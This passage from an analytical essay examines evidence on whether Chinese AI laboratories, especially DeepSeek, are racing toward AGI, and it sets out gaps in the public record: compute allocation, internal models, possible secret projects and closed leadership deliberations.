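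These interests justify asking for evidence but not rejecting a claim. Altman had something to gain in 2017, and no public evidence has since confirmed the project he described. The claim that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI also suits OpenAI's lobbying, but Liang's statements and his company's conduct support it.

### What the public record lacks

The most useful missing figure is how each Chinese laboratory divides its computing power between customers and research. DeepSeek's chips are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. If four-fifths of that capacity served customers, the equivalent of 4,000 H100s would remain for research. If one-fifth did, 16,000 would remain. The split could show whether a company mainly sells a product or mainly pursues AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few figures on how they use their chips, but no leading Chinese developer is confirmed to have published a similar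 breakdown.

Outsiders also do not know which models Chinese laboratories keep for their own use. China's registration rules apply to services for the public, so even the regulator may know little about a model used only inside the company. An unreleased model could matter a great deal for self-improvement, because a laboratory can use it to write code and run experiments long before any customer sees it.

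Classified programmes are even harder to judge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large secret project, and one would be difficult to hide completely. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts. Satellite images might show a data centre of that size and its power supply, but not whether it trained an advanced model or served ordinary cloud customers. A smaller project on existing machines could leave almost no visible trace.

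Graylin accepts that American policymakers may have intelligence assessments that the public cannot see. But in a report on AI in Wuhan, CSET finds that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress. In the same report, CSET treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation of a race to AGI and counts China's national government among those pursuing it. The lack of reliable tracking is a reason to be less confident in that conclusion.

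The largest gap in the sources is the discussions among China's top leaders. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team had come back to China. Foreign journalists have no comparable access to the Politburo, whose published summaries give the agreed position without the arguments that led to it. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of resources by the government or major investors, together with a new tone in public statements. Both would follow a decision to change strategy, so outsiders could learn of it only months later.
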